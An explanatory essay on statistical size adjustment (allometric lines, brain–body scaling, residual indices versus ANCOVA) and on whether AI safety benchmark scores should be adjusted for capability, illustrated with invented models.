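# Adjusting for size in biology and epidemiology, and whether AI safety scores should be adjusted for capability

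## Why size gets in the way of comparison, and what a residual is

Size adjustment is a family of statistical methods for comparing things that differ in size. Biologists use it on animals and plants, epidemiologists use it on people, and some AI researchers now use it on language models. Many traits grow with size, so a comparison of the trait is partly a comparison of size. A whale has a bigger brain than a rat partly because its whole body is bigger. Similarly, a more capable language model may score better on a safety test partly because it understands the test better.

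The usual remedy is to estimate the trait value expected at a given size, subtract it from the observed value, and keep the remainder. Applied to AI, this means reporting how far a model lies above or below the safety expected at its capability. The size variable is whatever one wants to remove from the comparison, such as body mass for the whale and the rat or general capability for the language model.

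### The allometric line

Most people's first idea is to divide. If large animals eat more, compare food eaten per gram of body. Nakagawa, Kar and colleagues (2017), in *Divide and conquer?*, object that division takes for granted that the trait rises in simple proportion to size. Many traits follow a power law instead, which the biologist Julian Huxley described in the 1920s from the claws of fiddler crabs:

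$$y = a x^{b}$$

In this equation, called the allometric equation, $x$ is size, $y$ is the trait, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that researchers estimate from data. When $b$ is 1, the trait stays in proportion to size. When $b$ is below 1, the trait becomes smaller relative to size as size increases.

If $b$ is 0.75, an animal sixteen times as heavy as another should have eight times as much of the trait, because 16 to the power 0.75 is 8. Dividing the trait by mass then gives the heavy animal half the value of the light one, even though each has exactly the amount expected for its mass. This overcorrects for the advantage of being large and puts heavier animals at a disadvantage.

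Taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line with slope $b$:

$$\ln y = \ln a + b \ln x$$

Allometry, the study of such relationships, grew out of the discovery that logged body measurements often fall very close to straight lines (Klingenberg, 2016, *Size, shape, and form*). Correcting for size remains one of its most common uses.

Real animals scatter around the line. The standard way to fit it, ordinary least squares, picks the slope and intercept that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. A residual is one of those vertical distances, the observed value minus the value the line predicts at that size. Zoologists have long ranked mammals' brains by their residuals, with mixed success. If $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 0.75, an animal of mass 16 should have a trait value of 16. If the observed value is 24, the residual is ln 24 minus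 ln 16, or about 0.41. Reversing the logarithm shows that the animal has 1.5 times the expected amount.

The slope depends on what the points represent. They can be measurements of one animal as it grows, adults of one species, or averages for many species. Klingenberg warns that analysts can confuse the effects of these sources of size variation when a dataset contains more than one. Similarly, a line fitted to small, medium and large versions of one company's language model may differ from one fitted to models from twenty companies. The points the analyst chooses to fit are the reference group, and every residual is relative to that group.

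### Safety scores and capability scores

Both scores come from benchmarks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines in its glossary as standardised tests for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks.

A safety score is a model's result on a test of safe behaviour, expressed so that higher means safer. Some results have to be reversed first. AgentHarm, for example, gives harmful multi-step tasks to an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) and records what share of each task's grading criteria the agent meets. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) subtract the average share from one, so an agent that meets 30% of the criteria gets a safety score of 0.70. Because the calculation does not include whether the agent refused, an agent that tries to do harm but lacks the skill gets a higher safety score than one that succeeds.

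R-Judge, another benchmark in the same paper, instead tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in stored records of agents at work. A model that reads carefully has an advantage. So there is no general rule for whether a safety score should rise or fall with capability, and a fitted line may slope up on one test and down on another.

A capability score is one number for a model's general ability. The same glossary defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them. That is too broad for any single test, so researchers combine several. Wang and colleagues average two: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. They first standardise each test, rescaling it so that the average model gets zero and the typical spread is one. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024),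 named for the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress, combines a dozen benchmarks, weighted to capture as much of the difference between models as one score can. "Adjusted for capability" always means adjusted for some such composite. Wang and colleagues say that theirs measures static knowledge and leaves out planning and tool use, which an agent also needs.

### Four residuals

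Take four invented models with capability and safety scores from 0 to 100. Least squares gives the line

$$\text{expected safety} = 40 + 0.5 \times \text{capability}$$

| Model | Capability | Safety | Expected safety | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 20 | 54 | 50 | +4 |
| Birch | 40 | 54 | 60 | −6 |
| Cedar | 60 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Elm | 80 | 82 | 80 | +2 |

Ash and Birch have the same safety score. Birch is more capable, so the line predicts a higher safety score for it, and its residual is ten points lower than Ash's. Ash is tied for last on the raw score but first on the residual. If someone publishes the residuals in the last column as a measure of each model's safety, they become residual scores.

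This example uses no logarithms. Capability scores are often standardised, which makes them negative for every model below the average, and negative numbers have no logarithm. AI researchers would borrow the fitted line and the subtraction from biology, with or without the power law. The intercept differs too. The power law has no intercept on the original scale, and *Rethinking ratio-based normalization towards model-based approaches in heart weight analysis* (2026) gives a biological reason for this: as body size approaches zero, so does organ size. Nothing similar holds for safety. A model with almost no ability might fail every question about ethics, or it might be harmless because it cannot do anything.

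Least squares with an intercept guarantees that the four residuals add up to zero, so some models will always lie below the line unless all of them lie exactly on it. If all four models became less safe and lost 20 points each, the line would also drop by 20 points and the residuals would not change.

There is a second way to take capability into account, which skips the column of residuals. The analyst puts capability into the regression next to the factor of interest:

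$$\text{safety} = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{method} + b_2 \times \text{capability} + e$$

"Method" is 1 for models that received some safety training method and 0 for the rest, and $e$ is what the equation leaves unexplained. Capability is now a covariate, a variable included to compare models at equal values of it. The coefficient $b_1$ estimates how much safer the models with the method are than equally capable models without it. Nakagawa and colleagues write the same equation for animals, with an experimental treatment in place of the method and logged body size in place of capability.

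### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Whether a covariate belongs in that equation depends on what causes what. Three arrangements matter, and they call for different treatment.

Children with bigger feet have had more schooling. Kalkhoven (2024), in *Athletic Injury Research*, uses this example to explain confounding. As children age, their feet grow and they advance through school, but foot size and schooling don't affect each other. Age is a confounder, a common cause of the two things under study. Comparing children of the same age removes the false connection, which is why adjusting for a confounder is right.

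Regular exercise lowers the risk of a heart attack, in part by lowering cholesterol. Cholesterol is therefore a mediator, a variable through which a cause has some of its effect. Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, points out that a study which compares only people with equal cholesterol will underestimate the benefit of exercise, because it leaves out the part that comes through cholesterol. This over-adjustment is a mistake only if the aim is to measure the whole effect. Someone who wants to know what exercise does by other routes has a reason to hold cholesterol fixed, though that analysis needs further assumptions.

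In the last arrangement, the variable adjusted for is a collider, meaning that two other variables affect it. Kalkhoven again uses children's feet as the example. Age and sex both affect shoe size, since feet grow with age and boys' feet tend to end up larger, but neither causes the other. Among children who wear the same size, the girls will tend to be older than the boys, because a girl usually needs more years to reach that size. Adjusting for shoe size therefore creates a connection between age and sex that didn't exist among the children as a whole.

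Capability could be a confounder, a mediator or a collider. If developers try a new safety method mainly on their strongest models, and strong models score well on safety anyway, capability is a confounder and the analysis should adjust for it. If the method makes models better at following instructions, and this raises both their capability and their safety, capability is a mediator, and adjusting for it hides part of the method's effect. If the method and good training data both raise capability, capability is a collider. Among equally capable models, those trained with the method will then tend to have had worse data. If bad data also makes models less safe, adjusting for capability will make the method look worse for safety than it is.

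We cannot tell from the scores alone which of these is happening. Nakagawa and colleagues similarly conclude that when a treatment changes both an animal's size and its appetite, researchers are unlikely to find out whether size drives appetite unless they already know something about the mechanism.

### Three questions for one number

People who ask for a capability-adjusted safety score may have different questions in mind, and the next sections test whether the procedure answers each one.

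Someone choosing between models may ask whether one is safer than others of the same ability. The residual is well suited to this question, which is descriptive rather than causal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment as an AI's propensity to put its abilities to uses that go against what people intend, what they value or the norms they follow. Comparing models of equal ability is one way to look for that propensity separately from ability. Ash's +4 answers the question well if it meets the ordinary conditions of measurement: the line has the right shape, the reference group is sensible, and four points is more than noise.

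A researcher is more likely to ask whether a method made models safer. That is a causal question, and *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a good description can mislead about causes. Yellow fingertips may help to predict gum disease because smokers have them, but nobody would expect cleaning them to prevent the disease. Similarly, every model trained with a certain method could lie above the line for reasons unrelated to the method. The researcher needs to know how those models would have scored without it. Adjusting for capability improves that estimate if capability is a confounder, but can make it worse if capability is a mediator or a collider.

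If a regulator wants to know how much harm a model could do, the capability that the residual removes is part of the answer. Ren and colleagues observe that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could do more harm in malicious hands. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, compare OpenAI's GPT-5 with its much older GPT-2. GPT-5 is better at nearly everything, but one may still judge it worse on safety because it could help with something like weapon design, which GPT-2 could not do.

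Yu and colleagues want benchmarks to treat risk as likelihood multiplied by severity, which can greatly change how the invented models compare. If the safety score is the percentage of harmful requests on which a model does no harm, Ash does harm on 46 of every 100 harmful requests and Elm on 18. If each of Elm's failures does ten times as much damage because Elm is much more capable, the totals are 46 for Ash and 180 for Elm. On these assumptions, Elm is about four times as dangerous as Ash, even though it has the best raw safety score of the four models and a residual above zero.

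Regulators also use the term marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the risk that a model's release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Marginal risk differs from a residual, although both compare a new model with existing ones. A model far more capable than any before it can be exactly on the line, with a residual of zero, and still add a great deal of risk.

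## Fitting the line: brain size and body size in mammals

For about a century, zoologists have tried to compare mammals' brains after removing the effect of body size, mostly hoping to rank species by intelligence. They now have brain and body masses for some 1,500 species, and the two are very strongly correlated. Even so, whether an animal's brain is above or below average for its body size can depend on which line is fitted.

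### The ratio and the quotient

The simplest measure is brain mass divided by body mass. *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures* gives ratios of 1.86% for men, 1.25% for bottlenose dolphins and 0.4% for chimpanzees. A shrew's ratio is higher than all three, at 10%. Small mammals get high ratios because brain mass scales with body mass to an exponent below 1, so dividing by body mass overcorrects. With an exponent of 2/3, a mammal a thousand times as heavy as another should have a ratio a tenth as large.

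James Tanner, a British researcher on human growth, made a similar case against ratios in medicine in 1949, and his version doesn't need a power law. Doctors compared patients by measurements such as the heart's output per kilogram of weight or per square metre of body surface. Dividing in this way amounts to drawing a straight line from the origin through the average person. The least-squares line is the same line only if

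$$r = \frac{s_x/\bar{x}}{s_y/\bar{y}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between size and the trait, and $s_x/\bar{x}$ and $s_y/\bar{y}$ are their standard deviations divided by their averages. Measurements rarely meet this condition. When the fitted line crosses the vertical axis above zero, per-weight standards put healthy small people above normal and healthy large people below it.

In the late 1960s the psychologist Harry Jerison replaced the ratio for brains with the encephalization quotient, or EQ. The idea behind it is that a larger animal needs more brain for breathing, moving and keeping its temperature steady, and can use whatever is left over for thinking. With both masses in grams,

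$$\text{EQ} = \frac{\text{brain mass}}{0.12 \times (\text{body mass})^{2/3}}$$

The denominator of EQ is the brain size expected for an average mammal of that weight, so an EQ of 1 is average. The logarithm of EQ is the species' residual from Jerison's line.

For a person of 65 kg with a brain of 1,350 g, raising the body mass in grams (65,000) to the power 2/3 gives about 1,617, and multiplying by 0.12 gives an expected brain mass of 194 g. The person's EQ is 1,350 divided by 194, or 7.0. An elephant of 5,000 kg with a brain of 4,600 g has an expected brain mass of about 3,510 g and an EQ of 1.3, which is above average for a mammal of its size.

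The exponent is disputed, however. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Venditti, Baker and Barton, 2024) describes two rival theories. If brain size scales with the body's surface area, the exponent should be 0.67, and if the energy used by brain tissue limits brain size, it should be 0.75. In 1981 the zoologist John Eisenberg published a formula with an exponent of 0.74, close to the second value, and a constant of 0.055. The constant has to change with the exponent, since a constant of 0.12 and an exponent of 0.74 would give the elephant an expected brain of nearly 11 kg.

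| Animal | Body | Brain | Brain ÷ body | EQ (Jerison) | EQ (Eisenberg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 20 g | 0.4 g | 2.0% | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Human | 65 kg | 1,350 g | 2.1% | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| Elephant | 5,000 kg | 4,600 g | 0.09% | 1.3 | 0.92 |

The elephant drops from 31% above expectation to 8% below it, and its lead over the mouse almost disappears. The human figure hardly changes, because the two lines cross at about 42 kg, which is not far from human body weight. So the choice of exponent matters most for animals at the ends of the range. Like the elephant, the most capable language models would be at the far end of the line, where a small error in the slope has the largest effect on the residual.

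### Least squares or reduced major axis

Most researchers after Jerison estimated the slope from data instead of taking it from theory, and the estimate depends on how they fit the line. Least squares minimizes only the squared vertical distances from the points to the line, which treats every body mass as exact. If the only specimens of a species were overfed zoo animals, however, its point would lie too far to the right. Errors like this across many species spread the points sideways and flatten the fitted line. A line that is too flat predicts brains that are too small for large species, so those species seem to have larger brains for their body size than they really do.

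A common alternative is the reduced major axis, which treats the two variables alike. Its slope is simply the ratio of their standard deviations:

$$b_{\text{RMA}} = \frac{s_y}{s_x} = \frac{b_{\text{OLS}}}{r}$$

(This formula is for a positive correlation, and OLS stands for ordinary least squares.) Because $r$ is below 1 in any real dataset, the reduced major axis is steeper than the least-squares line. For mammalian brains the difference is modest. Venditti and colleagues' fit implies a correlation of about 0.94, which raises a slope of 0.70 to 0.74. Klingenberg notes that different methods of fitting allometric lines agree closely when the points lie near the line and may diverge when they are scattered. If a safety score had a correlation of only 0.5 with capability, the reduced major axis would be twice as steep as the least-squares line, and the two sets of residuals could rank the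 models quite differently.

The steeper line isn't necessarily more accurate. Its slope is the ratio of two standard deviations, which doesn't depend on whether the variables are related, so the method draws a sloping line even through unrelated variables. It also attributes part of the scatter to errors in size. But much of the scatter in brain data is real, since some species have larger brains than others of the same body weight.

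The two methods also leave different residuals. Least-squares residuals have zero correlation with size in the sample, which is a consequence of how the method works. Residuals from the reduced major axis have a correlation with size of

$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{2}}$$

or about −0.17 when $r$ is 0.94 and −0.5 when $r$ is 0.5. Large species therefore tend to get low residuals, which defeats the purpose if the aim was to compare species without regard to size. Someone who wants to know how a species compares with others of the same measured weight should use least squares, even if the weights contain errors. The reduced major axis is at best a tool for a different job, estimating the underlying law when both variables are noisy, and a direct estimate of the measurement error would do that job better. (Noise in the residuals themselves is a separate problem.)

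### Species as relatives

Both methods treat each species as independent evidence, but related species often share traits inherited from a common ancestor. Venditti and colleagues' dataset includes 298 bats. If the common ancestor of those bats evolved a small brain, an ordinary regression counts that one event as 298 separate observations.

Phylogenetic regression corrects for this with an evolutionary tree. Chomicki and Renner (2019), in *Climate and symbioses with ants modulate leaf/stem scaling in epiphytes*, use it on tropical plants that house ants. As they explain, shared ancestry leads one to expect similar traits in related species, and the method removes this expected similarity with a matrix of covariances. The estimate is

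$$\hat{\beta} = (X^{\top}V^{-1}X)^{-1}X^{\top}V^{-1}y$$

Here $y$ contains the logged brain masses, $X$ contains a column of ones and the logged body masses, and $\hat{\beta}$ contains the intercept and slope. The matrix $V$ represents how much evolutionary history each pair of species shares. If no two species shared any history and all had equal variance, the formula would reduce to ordinary least squares.

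Two species that separated recently may share 90% of their history. If each has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, their average has a variance of 0.95, compared with 0.5 for two independent species. The second species adds almost no information, so the regression gives the pair only slightly more weight than a single species.

This changes the residuals in two ways. The slope and intercept move, because a large family of close relatives no longer dominates the fit. The residuals also no longer have to add up to zero, so the line can run below most of the points if most of them belong to one group with large brains.

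It does not make the residuals independent. A dolphin's residual still resembles those of other dolphins. Chomicki and Renner point this out for their plants and use a second phylogenetic test to compare residuals between groups. Anyone averaging the residuals of language models that share a base model would have the same problem.

### One line, many lines or a curve

In *The evolution of mammalian brain size* (2021), Smaers, Rothman and colleagues doubted that a single slope was adequate for all mammals. They fitted data from 1,311 living and 107 extinct species with a model in which both the slope and the intercept could change at any branch of the evolutionary tree. They found 30 groups with significantly different lines. The slope was 0.51 for the earliest mammals and only 0.23 in great apes and in pinnipeds (seals, sea lions and walruses), but it reached 1.10 in hominins (humans and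 their extinct relatives).

Differences this large can make residuals from a shared line misleading. On Smaers and colleagues' fitted lines, a typical 100 kg pinniped has a brain of about 270 g, while the line for most other carnivorans gives about 145 g. At two tonnes, the pinniped line gives about 530 g and the carnivoran line, extended to that weight, gives about 820 g. If we judged pinnipeds by the carnivoran line, the 100 kg animal would have 1.9 times the expected brain mass and the two-tonne animal only 0.65 times, even though both are typical pinnipeds. Smaers and colleagues conclude that comparisons of relative brain size are valid only among groups with similar slopes.

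Venditti and colleagues think that most of this variety comes from fitting straight lines to a curve. They noticed that orders with heavier species tend to have flatter slopes, with a correlation of −0.63 between an order's slope and its average body mass. So they added a squared term:

$$\log y = \alpha + \beta_1 \log x + \beta_2 (\log x)^2$$

The slope at any given size is now $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 \log x$. The estimate of $\beta_2$ is −0.019, so the slope falls by about 0.04 with each tenfold increase in body mass. Because mammals range in size from shrews to blue whales, the slope is about 44% lower for the largest mammals than for the smallest.

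They compared the single curve with a model that had a separate straight line for each order, using the Bayes factor, which measures how much better one model accounts for the data than another. They count anything above 2 as support, and the Bayes factor in favour of the curve was 156. The curve also did better in data from 1,182 bird species. It explains why large mammals so often get low EQs, because a straight line fitted to points that bend downwards predicts too large a brain for the largest animals.

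Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, extended the analysis to 4,679 species, including fish, reptiles and insects. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line can change whether a species' brain is larger or smaller than expected. For the sperm whale, the straight line predicts a brain of about 12 kg and the curve predicts about 7 kg. The real brain weighs about 7.8 kg, which is 35% below the line's prediction and 11% above the curve's.

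They also traced the curve to differences within species. In 376 vertebrate species with measurements from at least ten individuals each, larger species tended to have flatter within-species slopes. Once the model accounted for these slopes, no curvature across species remained. No one yet knows why larger species have flatter slopes. Venditti and colleagues had already tried metabolic rate in 572 mammals and the efficiency of brain wiring in 104, and neither removed the curve. Elephants and sea cows appear to be outliers even from the curve, so there is still no settled baseline for the elephant in the table above.

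I don't think the dispute over slopes is completely settled. The straight-line model that performed worse than the curve had one slope per order, but some of the sharpest changes in slope that Smaers and colleagues found are within an order. Great apes and hominins have similar average body sizes but slopes of 0.23 and 1.10, and a single curve in body size can't have two slopes at the same size. However, those slopes come from only 7 and 11 species, and the hominin slope could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 1.46. Venditti and colleagues account for humans differently, with a burst of brain evolution on one branch at 23 times the background rate. The curve seems the better default for mammals as a whole, with a few groups that need separate treatment.

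### When the body changes instead of the brain

Even a perfectly fitted line cannot show why a species is above it. The species may have evolved a bigger brain, which is how people usually interpret a high residual, or it may have evolved a smaller body.

Smaller bodies seem to have raised EQ in toothed whales. According to Smaers and colleagues, their brains and bodies both became smaller than those of early whales, but their bodies shrank faster. The fossil record leaves some doubt about this. In the dolphin family, bodies then shrank further while brains grew. With Jerison's exponent, a species whose body mass halves while its brain stays the same gains 59% in EQ. If its brain also shrinks by a tenth, it still gains 43%.

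Pinnipeds illustrate the reverse. Smaers and colleagues argue that pinnipeds' move into the water led to a wide range of body sizes without a matching range of brain sizes, so large pinnipeds get low EQs for reasons that have little to do with selection on the brain. *Controlling for body size leads to inferential biases in the biological sciences* criticizes most of the brain studies it reviews for inferring that ecology selected for relatively large brains without considering that selection may have acted on body size.

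For primates, however, Venditti and colleagues rule out shrinking bodies as the main reason for large relative brains. They reconstructed the changes along each branch of the mammalian tree and found that brain mass increased on more than 80% of primate branches and body mass on fewer than 65%.

If brains take a long time to catch up with bodies, a species that has recently evolved a larger body could also have a low residual for a while. AZoLifeSciences' *New Analysis Supports Brain Lag Hypothesis in Primate Evolution* (2026) summarizes work by the Oxford anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who argues that in some primate lineages the body grew first and the brain followed. In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, Dunbar puts the delay at 2 million years in one group and 8 million in another. Venditti and colleagues regard apparent lags as another by-product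 of fitting straight lines, and they cite earlier direct tests that found no lag. *Why big brains?* reports evidence of a lag in carnivores but not in primates, so the question remains open.

The same thing could happen to a language model. Elm, the most capable of the four invented models, had a capability of 80, a safety score of 82 and a residual of +2. If its developer released a compressed version with a capability of 60 and the same safety score, the residual would rise to +12 on the old line without any improvement in safety.

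### Does relative brain size predict intelligence?

These choices can decide which theory a study supports. Deaner, Nunn and van Schaik (2000), in *Comparative Tests of Primate Cognition*, observe that early studies attributed primate intelligence to ecological demands such as finding food, while later ones attributed it to the demands of social life. The two groups of studies also scaled brain structures differently. The obvious next step was to test against actual behaviour.

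Robert Deaner carried one out in 2007 with Karin Isler, Judith Burkart and Carel van Schaik. The team had already shown that some primates consistently outperform others across a broad range of cognitive tasks, and had used those results to estimate general cognitive ability. They then compared how well eight measures of brain size predicted that estimate. According to Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!*, the absolute sizes of the whole brain and of the neocortex, the outer layer that people often think of as the thinking part, were good predictors, but the measures that controlled for body size were not. Changing the statistical assumptions did not change the result.

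Later evidence supports this conclusion. *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* analyses memory tests on 41 species and finds that performance evolved together with total brain size, while EQ did not predict it. The relationship with brain size became tighter as the researchers removed species with few tested animals, as expected if noise had partly hidden a real effect. Gorillas and capuchin monkeys are also a well-known problem for EQ. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that ranking them by EQ gives the opposite order to ranking them by cognitive ability.

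Defenders of relative brain size reply that a larger body needs more brain to run it. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, accept that absolute size predicts primate cognition better but still want to account for body mass. A larger animal has more skin to sense with and sends nerve signals further. It compensates with thicker nerve fibres and more insulation, which leave fewer neurons in each gram of brain, and it devotes more of the brain to predicting its own movements. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* concludes that, of two species with brains of equal size, the one with the smaller body should have the cognitive advantage.

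Deaner largely agrees. According to the university's account, "completely controlling for body size is almost certainly a mistake", but some correction is probably necessary. Without one, brain size would predict that elephants and whales are smarter than people. It would also predict that men have higher IQs than women, since men's brains are larger on average, but there is no consistent sex difference in IQ.

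There is also a statistical reason why EQ could do badly in a test like Deaner's even if relative brain size mattered. *Whatever you want* points out that body size accounts for more than 90% of the variation in brain size among primates. The residual therefore varies very little, and measurement error makes up a larger part of it.

Absolute brain size also fails to predict cognitive ability in some cases. Researchers at the German Primate Center gave lemurs the same tests that others had given to monkeys and apes. Lemurs have relatively small brains for primates, but their scores hardly differed from those of the larger-brained species, according to Innovations Report's *Primate brain size does not predict their intelligence*. Brain mass, whether or not it is corrected for body size, also doesn't show which parts of the brain are large. Smaers and colleagues compare the polar bear with the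 California sea lion, which they describe as similar in average body size. The bear's brain is twice as big, but the sea lion has 3.6 times as much tissue in regions linked to higher cognition, relative to the regions that handle basic functions.

A fairer test would let the data determine how much to correct for the body. Because the logarithm of EQ is logged brain mass minus two-thirds of logged body mass, plus a constant, both sides of the argument are special cases of one regression:

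$$\text{cognition} = c_0 + c_1 \log(\text{brain}) + c_2 \log(\text{body}) + e$$

If only absolute brain size matters, $c_2$ is zero. If Jerison was right, $c_2$ is $-\tfrac{2}{3}c_1$, and a value in between means a partial correction. *Manipulation complexity in primates coevolved with brain size and terrestriality* includes both body mass and brain size in this way and reports that brain size is related to cognitive ability in its sample of primates. But brain and body mass rise together so closely that separating the two coefficients takes many species.

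Another way to estimate the correction is to compare males and females of the same species. In some primates the males are much heavier, but there is little reason to think they are cleverer, so the slope of a line through the male and female averages shows how much extra brain a bigger body needs. That slope is about 0.27. With that exponent, a primate ten times as heavy as another needs about 1.9 times as much brain to be equally clever, compared with 5.5 times under Eisenberg's formula.

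## Using residuals as data: bias and noise

The tests of relative brain size used residuals as data and compared them with cognition in a second step. A single regression that contains both size and the factor of interest can give a very different answer, even with perfect measurements, though many people would expect the same one. Measurement noise causes further problems, some of which affect both procedures.

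### Two procedures that look alike

Ecologists call the first procedure the residual index. They fit one line to all the animals, keep the residuals, and test whether the average residual differs between groups. The second procedure, the regression with size as a covariate, is called analysis of covariance (ANCOVA). In *On the misuse of residuals in ecology*, García-Berthou (2001) found the residual index in 8% of the 1999 papers in the *Journal of Animal Ecology* and 2% of those in *Ecology*.

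Four new invented models show the difference. Their safety scores have no noise, and each score is exactly 40 points, plus half a point for each point of capability, plus 10 points if the developer used a certain safety method.

| Model | Method | Capability | Safety | Residual from one line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | no | 20 | 50 | +1 |
| Hazel | no | 40 | 60 | −3 |
| Oak | yes | 60 | 80 | +3 |
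| Pine | yes | 80 | 90 | −1 |

The raw averages differ by 30 points, mostly because the models with the method are more capable. ANCOVA recovers the correct effect of 10. The residual index gives only 2, the difference between the average residuals of +1 with the method and −1 without it. Because capability and the method rise together, the slope of the line through all four models includes most of the method's effect, making it 0.7 instead of 0.5.

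This wrong slope is the first of García-Berthou's four objections. Another is that the residual index overstates the degrees of freedom, the amount of independent information left for estimating noise, because it ignores the slope already estimated from the data. This hardly matters in a study of 174 animals. But with four AI models, ANCOVA has one degree of freedom left and the residual index assumes two, which lowers the t value needed for significance at the 5% level from 12.7 to 4.3. The residual index also assumes that the slope is the same in every group, which researchers should check. Finally, residuals violate the assumptions of the usual tests even when the original data satisfy them. For example, the tests assume independent observations, but residuals from a least-squares line are not independent because they must add up to zero.

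*ANORES versus ANCOVA*, a note from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, presents the problem as less serious. It cites a 1985 paper by S. E. Maxwell which showed that testing residuals is less likely than ANCOVA to find an effect. According to the note, the difference should be small because ANCOVA already assumes similar slopes in the two groups. But similar slopes don't guarantee a small difference. In the example, both groups have a slope of exactly 0.5, and the residual index still loses four-fifths of the effect.

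Ceyhan and Goad (2009), in *A Comparison of Analysis of Covariate-Adjusted Residuals and Analysis of Covariance*, found that the residual index is safe to use only when the groups have parallel regression lines and the same average size. In their simulations, the residual index and analysis of covariance performed about equally well when the groups covered the same range of sizes, but the residual index did badly when each group had its own cluster of sizes. A developer who assigned a safety method to models at random would come close to meeting these conditions, as long as the method didn't change capability.

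ANCOVA is also less trustworthy when the groups form separate clusters. Here, every model with the method has a capability of at least 60 and every model without it has at most 40, so the estimate of 10 depends on both lines continuing straight across the gap. They do so only because the example was built that way.

### How much of the effect disappears

Freckleton (2002), in a paper with the same main title, *On the Misuse of Residuals in Ecology*, made a similar criticism of regressing residuals on a factor, which can be continuous, such as hours of safety training. When the factor is correlated with size, as is usual in ecological data, this method gives a biased estimate of the factor's effect, but ordinary multiple regression does not.

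The size of the bias follows from a short derivation. Suppose that

$$Y = \beta S + kC + e$$

where $Y$ is the safety score, $S$ is the factor of interest, $C$ is capability, and $e$ is noise unrelated to either. To keep the algebra simple, let $S$ and $C$ both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and let their correlation be $r$.

A regression of $Y$ on $C$ alone gives a slope of $k + \beta r$, not $k$, because capability gets credit for the part of $S$ that goes along with it. Subtracting this line leaves the residual

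$$R = Y - (k + \beta r)C = \beta(S - rC) + e$$

The analyst now regresses $R$ on $S$. Since $S$ has a variance of one, the slope is the covariance of $R$ and $S$:

$$\text{Cov}(R, S) = \beta(1 - r^2)$$

At a correlation of 0.5 the procedure keeps 75% of the true effect, and at 0.8 it keeps only 36%. In the four-model example the squared correlation, $r^2$, is 0.8, so the procedure keeps 20%, or 2 points out of 10. More data doesn't remove this bias, because the estimate converges on the wrong value.

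Astronomers have run into the same problem with type Ia supernovae, a kind of exploding star. These are all about equally bright once corrected for the duration and colour of their light, so astronomers use them to measure distances in space. Several teams made this correction first and then compared the residuals with the mass of each supernova's galaxy. Dixon (2021), in *Biases from Non-Simultaneous Regression with Correlated Covariates*, derived the factor $1 - r^2$ for this two-step method, then simulated supernovae with known effects, using the real durations, colours and galaxy masses from five datasets.

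Regressions that fitted everything at once recovered the true values every time. The two-step method underestimated the effect of galaxy mass by 10 to 30% in four datasets and by a factor of two in the fifth. The absolute correlations between duration and galaxy mass were only 0.25 to 0.37, so under the $1 - r^2$ formula the underestimate should have been 6 to 14%. Dixon attributes the difference to the irregular distributions of the real data, so even a modest correlation can bias the estimate more than the formula predicts.

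### Taking capability out of both variables

The calculation with residuals gives the right answer if the analyst removes capability from the factor as well as from the safety score. The residual of $S$ is $S - rC$, and since $R$ equals $\beta(S - rC) + e$, regressing $R$ on that residual gives exactly $\beta$.

In the example, regressing the method column (0, 0, 1, 1) on capability leaves residuals of 0.1, −0.3, 0.3 and −0.1. Each model's safety residual is ten times its method residual, so the slope is 10. (The correlation between two such columns of residuals is called a partial correlation.)

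This is the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. *The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (Ding, 2020) traces it to a 1907 paper by Yule. The theorem is pure algebra, so it holds for any dataset. Ding also shows that the ordinary standard errors from the two routes differ only because they use different degrees of freedom, so they are easy to correct.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, points out that residualizing the factor is crucial but residualizing the outcome is optional. Regressing the raw safety scores of 50, 60, 80 and 90 on the four method residuals also gives 10, although the standard error from this shortcut is wrong, and Ding notes that correcting the degrees of freedom doesn't fix it. The residual index residualizes only the outcome, so it omits the crucial step.

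Residualizing a factor by hand has no advantage over including both variables in one regression, and it can mislead. In *What residualizing predictors in regression analyses does*, Wurm and Fisicaro (2014) found the practice in at least a dozen papers in three leading psychology journals in 2012. They reanalysed the times ten people took to read seven sentences. The two predictors, the number of words in a sentence and the number of new "arguments" (roughly, the new things a sentence talks about), had a correlation of 0.70.

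Replacing word count with its residual left word count's coefficient and standard error the same as in the joint regression. But the coefficient for new arguments, which had not been significant in the joint regression, returned to its value from the regression without word count, and its standard error was too small. In the four-model example, an analyst who residualized capability instead of the method would get a method effect of 30 points, the raw difference, while appearing to have controlled for capability.

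If capability is a mediator, even the joint regression leaves out part of the method's effect.

### Three answers about crickets

Kelly, Tawes and Worthington (2014), in *Evaluating indices of body condition in two cricket species*, applied three methods to the same 174 field crickets and got three different answers. They were studying body condition, an animal's energy reserves, which biologists often estimate from how heavy it is for its length. The crickets had grown up on a good or a poor diet. They measured size by the length of the pronotum, a plate behind the head.

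Besides the residual index and ANCOVA, they used the scaled mass index, which estimates what each cricket would weigh at the average length $L_0$:

$$\hat{M} = M\left(\frac{L_0}{L}\right)^{b}$$

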